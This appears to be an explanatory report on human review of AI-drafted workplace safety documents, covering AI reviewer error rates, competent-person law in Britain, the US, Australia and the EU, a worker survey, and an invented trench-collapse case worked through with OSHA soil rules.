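Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an AI tool for systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe instructions and actions as well as broken parts. For each action, the analyst asks what happens if someone doesn't take it, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. A language model first lists the possible losses, the hazards and who or what controls the system. Ordinary software then creates a blank entry for each of the four questions about every action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why the question doesn't apply.

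The researchers then applied STPA to AI safety tools themselves, treating the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer as parts of the system. They identified several ways such a tool could fail:

- It keeps no record of a request to the model.
- The model version or its instructions change between runs without anyone noticing.
- Two models appear to disagree completely because they use different names for the same thing.
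- Someone emails a report that still contains known errors.
- A tampered system description steers the analysis away from a hazard.

These findings led to eight rules for the tool. For example, it now logs every request and runs eight automatic checks for problems such as vague wording, overconfidence and unverified standards. If a check finds an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email until someone fixes the error or an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

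When two strong models analysed the tool, they covered all eight rules. This is weak evidence that they could discover the rules, because their instructions already contained them. A weaker pair whose instructions contained no rules covered an average of 4.7 of the eight across three runs. That result is more informative, but the researchers measured coverage by searching for key phrases, and a separate AI judge agreed only moderately with that search (kappa = 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

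In one analysis, 75.6% of the safety requirements had a reference and the rest were left blank, which is better than an invented source. But no safety engineers scored the results independently. Tetteh and colleagues warn that the tool can miss hazards specific to a field or misjudge their severity, and they leave those judgements to a qualified reviewer. The blank entries also cover only what the model has already listed, so if it omits the diesel heater, the software won't include a question about what happens when nobody turns the heater off.

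### What an AI reviewer can check

An AI reviewer is most useful where the answer is in the draft or in a document it can open.

| An AI can check this from documents | Someone has to check this on site |
|---|---|
| Every hazard has a control beside it | The control is in place and works |
| The trench depth is the same on every page | The depth is correct |
| The cited regulation exists | The crew can follow it with the equipment they have |
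| The regulation applies in this country | Today's conditions match those in the draft |

Ordinary software is more reliable than a language model at finding empty fields, but a language model is better at detecting an entry that gives the crew no information, such as "as required".

In the test with planted errors, GPT-5.4 found 58% of factual errors and 53% of contradictions, but only 26% of failures to account for the intended setting and 21% of missing functions. Someone else would still need to find many errors of every type. Reviewers from other model families also sometimes flagged real tools or features as non-existent, probably because their training data didn't include them. A model could make the same mistake about a new regulation, so it should look up each citation in an official database instead of relying on memory.

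### The case for checking every draft

The best argument for AI review is that an AI doesn't get tired. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and they rush when work piles up. An AI can check the sixtieth draft of the week as thoroughly as the first, and if it rains overnight, it can recheck ten drafts before dawn. This may make it more dependable than a busy supervisor at spotting contradictions and foreign regulations, even if it misses some errors that a rested supervisor would catch.

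Someone still has to deal with an AI reviewer's comments. Claude's reviews in new conversations averaged 4.5 comments per text, and 3.1 of them matched no planted error, though some may have pointed to real faults. At that rate, the contractor with 60 drafts a week would get 186 such comments. Dismissing them at two minutes each would take 6.2 hours, slightly more than the six hours the contractor's five reviewers have to spare.

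A clean result could also make the human reviewer less careful. To reduce that risk, the firm can show the AI's comments only after the person has finished their own check, and never show that a draft has "passed".

### Testing a model before counting it as a reviewer

A firm should test which known errors a model misses before using it as a reviewer. The errors can come from past drafts, and the firm can insert some of its own. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used changes that would also suit safety drafts, such as altering a number so that it contradicts a table, overstating a claim or reversing a conclusion. The firm should also delete some hazards from the drafts, and include sound drafts to measure false alarms.

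Each model and the usual human reviewer then check the same drafts separately. In this invented example, the drafts contain 50 errors and the human reviewer misses 10.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Errors found among the 10 that the person missed | 1 | 6 |
| Errors that get past both the person and the model | 9 | 4 |

Model A finds more errors, but Model B is the better partner for this reviewer. Ten errors are too few to be sure, since finding 6 of 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The firm should add more errors to the test over time and repeat it when the developer updates the model.

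A firm can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both statements, both models are wrong about the same one. Depending on the test, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so the firm still needs known errors.

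If a model finds almost none of the errors that the human reviewer misses, the firm should count the draft as having had one reviewer, no matter how many errors the model finds in total.

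## Who may review and who answers for the result

An AI system can find errors in a draft, but it can't stop a job, and a regulator can't hold it responsible if someone gets hurt. A firm therefore needs people who can check the draft properly and answer for the result, though the person with the most formal responsibility is often not the one who knows the job best.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to know the hazard and the site, and to understand how the AI fails. They also need enough time and the authority to reject the draft.

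Suppose an AI system drafts a lockout procedure for a packing machine. Lockout means cutting off every source of energy to a machine and locking the switches and valves so nobody can restart it while people work on it. The draft has no step for releasing compressed air, which can move the machine's arm even after the electricity is off. A reviewer who doesn't know about this hazard won't notice the omission. Another may know about it but not know that a fitter added a second air tank last year. A reviewer who knows both, but hasn't been told that AI drafts often fail by leaving things out, may still trust the draft because every regulation it cites is correct. If they have only ten minutes for the check, none of them will have time to inspect the machine. A reviewer who does find the second tank but can't delay the job can only send an email, which may go unread.

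Few people have everything on that list.

| Person | Usually has | May lack | How the firm can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety adviser at head office | Knowledge of the rules and the most serious hazards | A recent look at the site | Pay for a visit or arrange a video call |
| Site supervisor | Knowledge of the crew and today's conditions | Freedom to delay a job they have to finish on time | Let someone outside the project decide whether work can start |
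| Experienced maintenance worker | Knowledge of the machine and its faults | Power to refuse a manager's plan | Put the right to stop the job in writing |
| Outside consultant | Expertise in an unusual hazard | Knowledge of the site and of the AI tool's mistakes there | Share incident reports and test results |
| IT manager | Understanding of how the AI fails | Knowledge of the hazard | Ask them to train reviewers instead of signing |

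Two reviewers can make up for each other's gaps, as long as at least one of them can stop the job. HSE's *A competent person* explains that the competence needed depends on how complex the situation is, so a supervisor who can check an assessment for ladder work may not be able to check one for entering a chemical tank.

### Competent people in British and US law

Hartlepool Borough Council's *Health and Safety at Work* summarises the law as requiring British employers to make "suitable and sufficient" risk assessments. *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* also require them to appoint one or more competent persons to help them comply. A competent person must have "sufficient training and experience or knowledge and other qualities" to give that help properly. If an employer has a competent employee, it must appoint that person in preference to an outsider. If it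 uses an outsider, it must tell them what it knows or suspects could affect people's safety.

The Regulations require the number of competent persons, the time they have and their resources to be adequate for the firm's size and risks. A firm that gives one adviser far more AI drafts than they can read may therefore be breaking the law, even if the adviser is well qualified. But the definition of a competent person doesn't require authority to stop work, and this part of the Regulations doesn't require a competent person to sign each risk assessment.

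HSE considers that existing law already applies to AI, because the law sets goals without specifying the technology. Employers must assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. This seems to include using AI to write risk assessments, since a hazard left out of an assessment can injure someone, although HSE's statement does not mention that use. HSE plans to publish new guidance on how the law applies to AI in 2026/27. It is also researching how relying on machines for some of our thinking affects performance in high-hazard industries, which is relevant because reviewers who rely on AI may lose skill.

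The US construction rules put more weight on authority. They define a competent person as someone who can identify existing and predictable hazards and is authorised to take prompt action to eliminate them. They require a competent person for certain tasks, such as inspecting a trench after rain. A consultant who can recognise a dangerous trench wall but can only recommend that the crew leave would not meet the definition. The requirement is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the plan for the trench.

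Under the British definition, a firm could appoint a knowledgeable adviser whom managers ignore. Under the US definition, a firm could give a supervisor full authority but no time to use it, because the definition covers ability and authorisation but not workload. A firm in either country would do well to meet both standards.

### Australian guidance and the New South Wales law

Safe Work Australia, which develops national policy but does not enforce the law, issued guidance on AI in July 2026. It advises businesses to manage AI like any other source of risk, by identifying hazards, assessing and controlling the risks, and checking that the controls work. Businesses must consult workers before introducing technology that may affect health and safety. They must also review their controls before a change that could create risks the controls don't cover, and the guidance gives a software update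 as an example. For a firm that uses AI to draft method statements, a new version of the model could be such a change.

The guidance suggests human oversight and audits as a control, but it also lists jobs that involve more reviewing of AI output, and work that has become less stimulating, as possible sources of risk. Someone who spends every shift reading accurate drafts may be bored and less likely to spot the rare bad one. Rotating reviewers between reading drafts and visiting sites could help with both problems.

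Safe Work Australia also says that people who design AI for workplaces must give businesses adequate information about the hazards they have identified and what the designers or the business should do about them. A business buying a drafting tool could therefore ask its developer which kinds of hazard the tool tends to omit.

New South Wales has gone further by changing its law. Grellman and Duan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and workplace safety*, explain that the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 extends employers' safety duties to risks from AI, automated monitoring and similar systems. Employers cannot avoid liability by blaming the software or its supplier.

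The Act names four concerns: excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive surveillance and unlawful discrimination. These cover how software manages workers, not whether a hazard list is complete, so an AI draft that omits carbon monoxide would have to come under the employer's general duty to keep workers safe. The Act may be more useful to the reviewer. If a firm's software set a safety adviser a target of approving 20 method statements an hour, that could count as an unreasonable performance measure.

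### The European Union's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act sets detailed human oversight duties only for systems it classes as high-risk. Firms that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The developer must design the system so that those people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.

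The listed high-risk uses include recruitment, assigning tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, and safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. A language model that drafts a method statement for a trench would probably not be covered, but a system that decides which worker goes into the trench based on their behaviour on earlier jobs could be.

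The Act requires a second reviewer for one use, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a street camera with a database. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately, so the second person cannot simply countersign the first person's decision. EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. No similar rule applies to safety advice, although a wrong lockout procedure can do more harm than a wrong match.

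The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, which include biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Firms that use high-risk systems should confirm which dates now apply.

### Regulators on AI-written documents

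WorkSafeNB, the New Brunswick regulator, is one of two North American regulators that have directly addressed AI-written documents. It has found AI-generated documents that cite foreign laws and omit hazards, but it still allows employers to use AI for drafting. According to Canadian HR Reporter, WorkSafeNB tells employers in its advisory to review the content before putting it into practice and to check that every legal reference is accurate, current and specific to the province. Using AI does not reduce the employer's duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable care to prevent harm and comply with the law.

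The other is the US Food and Drug Administration, in its warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, the drug manufacturer whose AI agent never mentioned process validation. The FDA treated the firm's failure to review its AI-generated documents as a violation in itself. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation. The quality unit approves or rejects a drug company's procedures, so the person who clears a document should also have the power to reject it.

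The letter is the agency's own view, not a court ruling, and it applies drug manufacturing rules that don't cover building sites. The firm also had serious problems unrelated to AI, including insects and filth that inspectors found in the building and products it had released without testing them for microbes. EHS Today's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* argues that Purolea's problem also arises in workplace safety, because someone competent still has to know whether a document matches the law and the operation.

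| Place | Main requirement | How it applies to AI safety advice |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Adequate risk assessments, and competent help with enough time | Applies whoever or whatever wrote the draft |
| United States, construction | For certain tasks, someone who can identify hazards and has authority to correct them | Applies to the task, with no special rule for AI drafts |
| Australia, model laws | Control of risks from AI, and consultation with workers | Applies through general duties |
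| New South Wales | Control of risks from digital work systems | Names workloads and monitoring, but not errors in drafts |
| European Union, AI Act | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Probably excludes most drafting tools |
| New Brunswick | Employer's review of AI-drafted safety documents | Applies directly |
| United States, drug manufacturing | Clearance by an authorised person from the quality unit | Applies directly, but only to drug manufacturing |

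In most of these places, the employer remains responsible for the advice, but the law doesn't specify who must check an AI draft or how. Professional bodies have tried to fill in some of that detail.

### Professional guidance on signing

Healey, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Guidance for UK Occupational Health* for the Society of Occupational Medicine. They want qualified occupational health staff to review all AI-generated content and check it against source documents before anyone uses it. Clinicians must have the time and resources to do this. Professionals must also stay within their own competence and not use AI to extend it. Under that rule, an adviser who knows nothing about solvents could not use a fluent AI draft to assess a solvent tank, however carefully they read it.

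The guidance also recommends a register of where the organisation uses AI and what results from it. If a firm discovers that a tool has been giving the wrong exposure limit, the register would help it find every affected document. The organisations behind the guidance accept no liability for the consequences of following it, so the professional and the employer still have to answer for the result.

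Engineers have a longer tradition of personally signing their work. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans not prepared under their direction and control. An engineer can reasonably claim to have directed an AI-assisted trench support design if they chose the inputs, repeated the main calculations and could change the result, but not if they only skimmed a finished design.

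The Get It Right Initiative, an industry group that works to reduce building errors, offers UK construction firms a model AI policy. Under the policy, people remain accountable for every decision that affects safety, and the rules cover subcontractors and suppliers as well as employees. This broader coverage is useful on a shared site, where one contractor may rely on a lifting plan that another contractor's AI system drafted.

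### What workers say about review

In September 2026, TRADESAFE, a US company that sells lockout devices and other safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports that 399 of them knew something about how their workplace produced safety documents. Of those 399, 51% said their organisation used generative AI to help write the documents.

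Opinions on whether anyone independently reviewed the AI drafts before use depended heavily on the respondent's job.

| Role | Share reporting independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

Herbert Post, a vice president at TRADESAFE, suggested that leaders may believe in a check that workers don't see. That could explain why only 31% of frontline workers knew how their workplace produced safety documents, compared with 76% of leaders. It explains safety professionals' answers less well, because they would often be doing the check themselves.

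The gap of 51 percentage points between leaders and safety professionals is probably not due to chance, which would rarely produce a difference that large even with only 20 people in each group. But the two groups may work for different companies, and they may mean different things by "independent". A leader might count a colleague who reads the first reviewer's notes and agrees, while a safety professional might not. The survey doesn't show that three-quarters of leaders are wrong, but a leader who believes someone reviews every draft should ask to see the records.

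Thirty-six percent of respondents had seen an AI-generated safety document with a problem such as an outdated requirement, a vague instruction or a missing step. This may understate omissions, since workers can report a missing step only if they know it should be there. The 20% who had seen an adverse outcome included 11% who had seen a near miss, 7% a minor injury and 3% a serious injury. These figures are not injury rates, because several workers may have seen the same accident and they judged for themselves whether the document had caused it. TRADESAFE also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to bad lockout procedures.

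Only 18% said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content. Some of the other 82% probably have an employer with a policy they have never heard of, but such a policy would not much help a worker who finds a mistake on the night shift and needs to know whom to call.

In a small experiment, TRADESAFE also showed respondents a safety procedure that contained a mistake and randomly varied how the company had produced it. These were the results when the mistake led to a serious injury.

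| How the company produced the procedure | Share blaming leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI draft without review | 56% |
| Written by a person | 49% |
| AI draft with review | 39% |

If about a third of the 514 workers saw each version, the 17-point difference between the two AI drafts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 7-point difference between the unreviewed AI draft and the human-written procedure could be. Only 9% of those who saw the unreviewed AI draft blamed the employee who had handled the document.

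Respondents were less likely to blame leaders or the safety department when someone had reviewed the AI draft. Some may have blamed the reviewer instead, but the reported results don't show whether they did. A company could therefore protect its reputation by adding a reviewer even if the review didn't improve safety.

### Does a named signatory make the check real?

Post wants a named person to sign each lockout procedure or emergency instruction and answer for it. Without one, he argues, "the AI got it wrong" becomes the default excuse. With a name on the document, the crew also knows whom to ask when a step makes no sense, and an investigator knows whom to interview after an accident. The signer has a personal reason to look at the machine instead of assuming someone else did.

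Workers' support for review by a qualified person is weaker evidence of its value than it seems. In the survey, 78% said that such review increases their trust in a safety document. But a signature could also increase their trust in a bad procedure, which may make them less likely to question it.

The opposing view is that the signatory may take the blame for a system that other people chose. Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report on a February 2026 workshop for the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of UK health professionals. They warn against creating "moral crumple zones", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame, protecting the organisation that bought the machine and the company that built it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers.

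Some participants worried that employers would push professionals to use AI to save time, then not give them enough time to check its output. One group suggested that regulators' guidance could help a professional tell an employer, in effect, "you have to give me time". Others thought existing rules were enough. They compared AI notes to dictated notes, which clinicians have always been responsible for checking after someone else types them.

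The comparison with dictation works better for clinical notes than for hazard lists. A clinician who dictated the notes knows what they should contain and can notice a missing sentence. The reviewer of an AI risk assessment may never have known about a hazard missing from it. Making the reviewer responsible doesn't give them that knowledge, although it may encourage them to ask the crew.

The workshop's findings are a list of concerns. They are not formal guidance, and they don't show how often reviewers take unfair blame. The workshop's 38 participants included 17 service users and 16 people from regulators. Professionals who use AI, the people most likely to become signatories, were not represented because they had separate events.

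It is easier to calculate whether a reviewer has enough time. In the earlier example, a contractor produced 60 drafts a week, and each needed at least 20 minutes of checking. If the contractor assigns one manager to sign all 60 and allows ten hours a week for it, each draft gets ten minutes. The manager can't check them all properly, however much they fear the consequences, and might sign all 60 without adequately checking any.

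In the hospital evidence, too, assigning responsibility for a check did not ensure that it happened as intended. The nurses Westbrook's team observed rarely checked doses independently, even when policy required it.

A named signatory is useful when that person has the time, knowledge and power to check the advice. Otherwise, the signature can make things worse, because the crew and senior managers may assume that someone has done the check. Before naming a signatory, the firm should ask what would happen if that person refused to sign a draft an hour before the shift. If the job would go ahead anyway, the firm needs a different signatory or a different rule about who can start work.

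### Dividing responsibility

Most of this dispute arises because one person is expected to sign for decisions that several people made. Risk & Insurance's *AI Adoption in EHS Has Moved Beyond Experimentation* covers a survey report that recommends defining where AI only supports a decision and where a person remains accountable. A firm can extend this recommendation by naming the person who answers for each decision.

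| What went wrong | Who should answer within the firm |
|---|---|
| The reviewer recorded a gas test that nobody did | The reviewer |
| The supervisor told the AI that the pipes were empty without checking | The supervisor |
| The reviewer had ten minutes for an hour's check | The manager who set the schedule |
| The firm used the tool on a kind of job where it had failed tests | The person who approved the tool for that work |
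| The crew started work after the reviewer had refused the draft | The manager who allowed the job to start |

This is a way to organise work, and a court may divide legal liability differently. The employer usually keeps its duties regardless of its internal policy. A developer that knew about a serious fault and did not warn its customers may also be liable.

Some workshop participants pointed out that a professional can be responsible for an error without deserving a penalty, for example when pressure from the organisation contributed to it. A reviewer who expects punishment for every missed hazard may hide mistakes that the firm could learn from. Recording a gas test that was never done is different, because nobody can rely on a record that might be false.

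Reviewers who sign should record what they checked and how long they had, so that a later investigator can see whether the check was possible. A reviewer who has ten minutes for an hour's work should not sign, and should record why. The job then waits until the manager finds someone with time to do the check.

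## A written review procedure, worked through for a trench

A firm should decide in advance who can reject a draft, to avoid arguing about it half an hour before a shift. The written procedure needs only two or three pages, and a supervisor beside the trench should be able to find the right rule on a phone.

### What to put in the procedure

| Part | Example for a contractor that digs trenches |
|---|---|
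| Permitted uses | Drafting job hazard analyses and briefings from information that someone has checked |
| Forbidden uses | Choosing the soil class, declaring the air safe or deciding that a crew can enter |
| Job information | Dimensions, soil class, date of the soil test, water, traffic, buried services, equipment and the space available |
| Reviewers | For a trench 5 feet deep or more: the competent person, a safety adviser and a member of the crew |
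| Record | The AI model and version, the request, the unedited draft, each change and the reason for it |
| Sign-off | The competent person signs at the trench after seeing the controls in place |
| Expiry | The end of the shift, or earlier if it rains or another listed condition changes |
| Challenges | Any worker can stop the job, and someone other than the signatory must answer before it restarts |
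| Disagreements | The more cautious option applies until an engineer from outside the project decides |

A trench collapse can kill, and the wall can look sound until it falls. That puts the job in the top group of the sorting method described earlier, so the example has three reviewers.

The record includes the request because a mistake may have started there. If a supervisor typed "Type B soil" and the trench was in wet sand, an investigator with only the finished document couldn't tell whether the supervisor or the AI had made the error. The unedited draft shows what the reviewers changed. The version number helps the firm find other affected drafts if it later discovers that an update introduced a fault.

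Workers need a way to challenge the advice without going through the person who signed it. Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, reviewed 216 sources on how AI could harm workers. Of these, 93 discussed threats to workers' autonomy and voice, including being unable to contest unfair treatment. Another 35 discussed loss of skill through dependence on AI, which can leave people less able to respond when a system makes an error. These counts show how much has been written about each problem, not how common it is. The review also left out sources that dealt only with using AI for safety work, so it is only indirect evidence that workers need a way to challenge AI safety advice.

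### What published frameworks cover

The Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026) summarises the Canadian research institute's framework for seven stages in the life of an AI system, from defining its purpose to retiring it. Several of its recommendations belong in a review procedure. Firms should test how a system responds to high-risk requests, tell workers how to raise concerns, and check incident reports for signs that AI contributed. When they retire a system, they should document how it worked.

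The framework does not cover how many people should check a draft, who signs it or when the approval expires. Bierbrier and Jetha (2026), in *Integrating occupational health and safety into the artificial intelligence system life cycle*, wrote it for AI in general and call it a first step. They based it on existing literature and did not test whether firms that follow it have fewer accidents.

A second proposal comes from work funded by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency. In *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace*, Sadowski and Howard (2025) summarise the idea of "algorithmic hygiene", which would link an AI system's characteristics to specific harms, much as industrial hygiene does for chemicals. They separate controls that an employer can apply through the design of the work from those that only the software's developer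 can apply. For a trench, the employer can require a fresh soil test every morning, while the developer could prevent the tool from producing a draft until someone enters the test date.

The longer article behind the proposal, Sadowski's *You vs. the Robot Factory* (2025), gives the example of a ventilation system trained in dry California that malfunctions in humid Florida. It also recommends asking whether a job needs AI at all. Calculating the width of a sloped trench, for instance, takes one line of arithmetic, which a spreadsheet can do reliably. Sadowski developed the framework from an informal literature review and conversations with specialists, and the article does not necessarily represent NIOSH's official position. It offers no rules for signing or recording a review.

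ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers roles, competence, documents, planned changes and internal audits. According to Bastion, a compliance vendor, its controls also include a channel for reporting concerns about AI. In March 2026, the European standards body CEN adopted the text without changes.

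The standard suits a firm that wants auditors to check its management of AI, but by design it "avoids specific guidance on management processes". According to slides from the University of Edinburgh, its controls for the life of an AI system also leave many details undefined. A contractor could probably meet the standard without deciding what happens to an approved draft when it rains. The safety regulations for trenches cover this better than any of the AI frameworks.

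### US rules on soil, slopes and rain

Sloping the sides of a trench is one way to stop it from collapsing, and the slope required depends on the soil. OSHA's *Soil Classification* divides soil into Types A, B and C, from most to least stable, and requires a competent person to determine the type using at least one visual and one manual test. For clay soils, the type depends mainly on how much pressure the soil can take before it fails. Sand is Type C, and so is any soil with water seeping freely from it.

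OSHA's *Sloping and Benching* gives the steepest slope for each class as horizontal distance to vertical height. Since both sides slope outwards, the width at the top is:

width at top = width at base + 2 × depth × slope

The table applies this to a trench that is 10 feet deep and 3 feet wide at the base.

| Soil class | Strength of clay soil (tons per square foot) | Steepest slope | Width at top |
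|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1.5 or more | ¾:1 | 18 feet |
| Type B | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1:1 | 23 feet |
| Type C | 0.5 or less | 1½:1 | 33 feet |

These slopes are for the most favourable site conditions. If the ground shows signs of distress, such as cracks or soil trickling down the face, the crew must cut the sides back by at least another ½:1. In Type C soil, that would make the trench 43 feet wide at the top. Where traffic or equipment puts weight on the ground nearby, a competent person must decide how much flatter the sides need to be.

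If people are likely to enter a trench, OSHA's *Specific Excavation Requirements* call for a competent person to inspect it before work starts, as needed during the shift and after every rainstorm. If the inspector finds signs of a possible collapse, anyone exposed must leave until the trench is safe.

After rain, a competent person has to assess any change in the soil and reclassify it if necessary, because rain doesn't automatically turn Type B soil into Type C. An AI system with access to a weather forecast could remind the crew to inspect, but it couldn't determine the new class without a test.

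### Monday: the first approval

This case is invented. A contractor is laying a sewer pipe beside a road, in a trench 10 feet deep, 3 feet wide at the base and 60 feet long. A fence stands 28 feet from the road. The crew will dig on Monday and climb in to lay the pipe on Tuesday.

The foreman, who is the competent person, examines clay from a trial hole and tests it with a pocket penetrometer, a small probe that estimates the soil's strength. It reads 1.0 ton per square foot, so he classifies the soil as Type B and enters that in the request. The AI drafts a job hazard analysis with 1:1 slopes, an opening 23 feet wide, high-visibility vests, a check for buried services and a ladder at one end.

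Each reviewer writes a list of hazards before opening the draft, and each then finds something different missing from it. The foreman notices that someone at the far end would be 60 feet from the ladder, when the limit is 25 feet. He adds a second ladder and places the two 15 feet from opposite ends of the trench.

The safety adviser confirms that the width is correct and then asks about traffic, which the request didn't mention. The road authority agrees to close the nearest lane until Wednesday but won't let the contractor dig it up. The excavator and trucks will stay at the end of the trench, and the trucks will take the soil away because there is no room to pile it beside the opening.

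The third reviewer is one of the pipe layers. He says he usually stands under the pipe to guide it as the excavator lowers it, which OSHA forbids. The crew will instead stand clear and guide it with ropes. The foreman signs the amended analysis for Monday's shift only, and the crew digs the trench.

### Tuesday: after the rain

An inch of rain falls overnight. At 06:30, the foreman looks into the trench from the end and sees water at the bottom and more trickling in low on one side. Monday's approval has expired, so nobody may enter without a new one.

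He has the excavator scrape fresh clay from near the bottom. His thumb sinks in easily and the penetrometer reads 0.4, which makes the soil Type C. At 06:50, he tells the crew to stay out and puts a barrier across the ladders. As the competent person under the US rules, he has the authority to do this without a manager's permission.

The foreman could have missed the change by testing clay from higher up, where the water had drained away. OSHA's *Compliance Directive for the Excavation Standard, 29 CFR 1926, Subpart P* (2021) tells inspectors that the protection must suit the soil at the lowest level, because that soil supports everything above it. Monday's reading may also have been too high, since a pocket penetrometer works properly only in saturated or nearly saturated soil.

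He then asks the AI for a new draft. If he had reused Monday's request, the AI would probably have produced another plan for Type B soil. He enters Type C soil and mentions the water, but forgets the fence. The AI proposes 1½:1 slopes, a 33-foot-wide opening and a pump.

The safety adviser works from her office with the site plan, the photographs and the AI's draft, but not the foreman's test results. She calculates that a Type C trench would be 5 feet too wide for the space. From the photographs, she thinks the water ran in from the surface and the soil is still Type B. That would be convenient, because the trench is already 23 feet wide. She could still be wrong about the soil class, even if her arithmetic is correct.

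The foreman and the adviser now compare their answers and disagree, so the more cautious class applies and the trench stays empty. An engineer from outside the project reads the evidence for each view without being told who holds which. She chooses Type C because the strength reading is below 0.5, which puts the soil in that class wherever the water came from.

Since the slopes won't fit, the engineer replaces them with a trench box, a frame that protects the people inside if the walls collapse. According to the manufacturer's data, the hired box can withstand Type C soil at 10 feet. The excavator lowers the box while nobody is in the trench, then fills the gaps beside it so that a collapse can't push it sideways. The crew will work only inside the box, use a ladder there, and leave whenever the excavator lifts the box to the next stretch.

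The pipe layer reads the new plan and asks which pump they will use. The contractor's pump runs on petrol and usually stands at the edge of the trench, where its exhaust could put carbon monoxide into the air the crew breathes. Neither the AI nor the other reviewers had identified this hazard. The crew hires an electric pump, and the foreman will test the air before anyone enters. The pipe layer might have missed the danger of the walls collapsing, because he has worked in wet trenches for years without an accident.

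At 13:00, the foreman checks the box for damage, tests the air, watches the pump running and signs. The crew starts work six hours late.

### The final record

| Item | Entry for Tuesday |
|---|---|
| AI system | Model name and version, run at 07:15 |
| Request | Type C soil with water in the trench; fence not mentioned |
| AI's draft | Saved unedited; slopes of 1½:1, 33 feet wide at the top |
| Soil evidence | Clay from near the bottom, 0.4 tons per square foot; photographs of water |
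| Work stopped | By the foreman at 06:50, before anyone entered |
| Disagreement | Foreman: Type C. Adviser: Type B. Engineer chose Type C because of the strength reading |
| First change | Trench box instead of slopes, because only 28 feet are available |
| Second change | Electric pump instead of petrol, because exhaust could collect in the trench |
| Approval | Signed by the foreman at 13:00 after checking the box, air, ladder and pump |
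| Expiry | End of shift, or earlier if it rains, the water rises or the lane reopens |

OSHA does not require a written record of daily trench inspections. The US Forest Service's *Excavations, Trenching, and Shoring (29 CFR 1926.650)* requires one and calls for keeping it both at the excavation and in the job files. A written record makes it easier to answer an OSHA inspector, who may ask which soil tests the competent person did and whether conditions have changed.

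Anyone reading this record later can see that the AI's second draft was reasonable given the information it received, and that the missing fence was the foreman's mistake. The contractor can make "available width" a required field in the request, so the next foreman doesn't have to remember it.

### Review time and the cost of a wrong approval

Suppose the three reviewers each spent an hour on the draft on each of the two days, and the engineer spent one hour on Tuesday, for a total of seven hours. If the foreman's two hours count as the inspection the law required anyway, the review added five hours. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, it cost $500.

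The delay cost more. Four workers waited six hours, which comes to $2,400, and hiring the box and pump cost another $1,100. Most of this $3,500 was due to the wet soil rather than the review, because a foreman working alone would also have had to keep the crew out.

A cubic yard of soil can weigh more than a ton, so a collapse can kill someone within minutes. If the contractor counts a death as a loss of $10 million, the extra review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one by more than:

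$500 / $10,000,000 = 1 in 20,000

Even if the contractor counts the delay as a cost of review, the total is $4,000 and the threshold is 1 in 2,500. Nobody has measured how much a second or third reviewer reduces the risk in a trench like this one. But sending people between leaking clay walls that are too steep for the soil probably has a much higher risk than 1 in 2,500.

The same figures support the rule for disagreements. Treating the soil as Type C would have wasted about $3,500 if the adviser had been right, whereas treating it as Type B could have killed the pipe layers if the foreman was right.

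The contractor could have avoided most of the delay by planning for Type C soil from the start. OSHA does not require soil tests if the employer provides the protection that Type C soil needs. Engineers Construction, a contractor, generally assumes Type C. It requires approval from one of two named people to rely on a better class, and the competent person must then assess the soil at least daily and document the results. If the contractor in the invented case had assumed Type C, it would have known on Monday that a sloped trench wouldn't fit beside the road. The crew could have installed the box as they dug, and after the rain they would have needed only an inspection, a pump and an air test.

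## Measuring whether review keeps working

A review procedure can work in its first month and later stop working without anyone noticing. The easiest thing to count is how often reviewers change the AI's drafts, but a fall could be a good or bad sign.

Suppose a firm's AI drafts contained 20 serious errors per 100 drafts last year, and reviewers corrected 12 of them. This year they have corrected only 3 per 100 drafts.

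| Errors per 100 drafts | In the AI's drafts | Share that reviewers find | Corrected | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| This year, if the AI has improved | 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| This year, if the reviewers have stopped looking | 20 | 15% | 3 | 17 |

Both explanations fit the three corrections, but crews would face over eight times as many errors under the second. To tell them apart, the firm has to measure the share of errors that reviewers find, and for that it needs some errors it already knows about.

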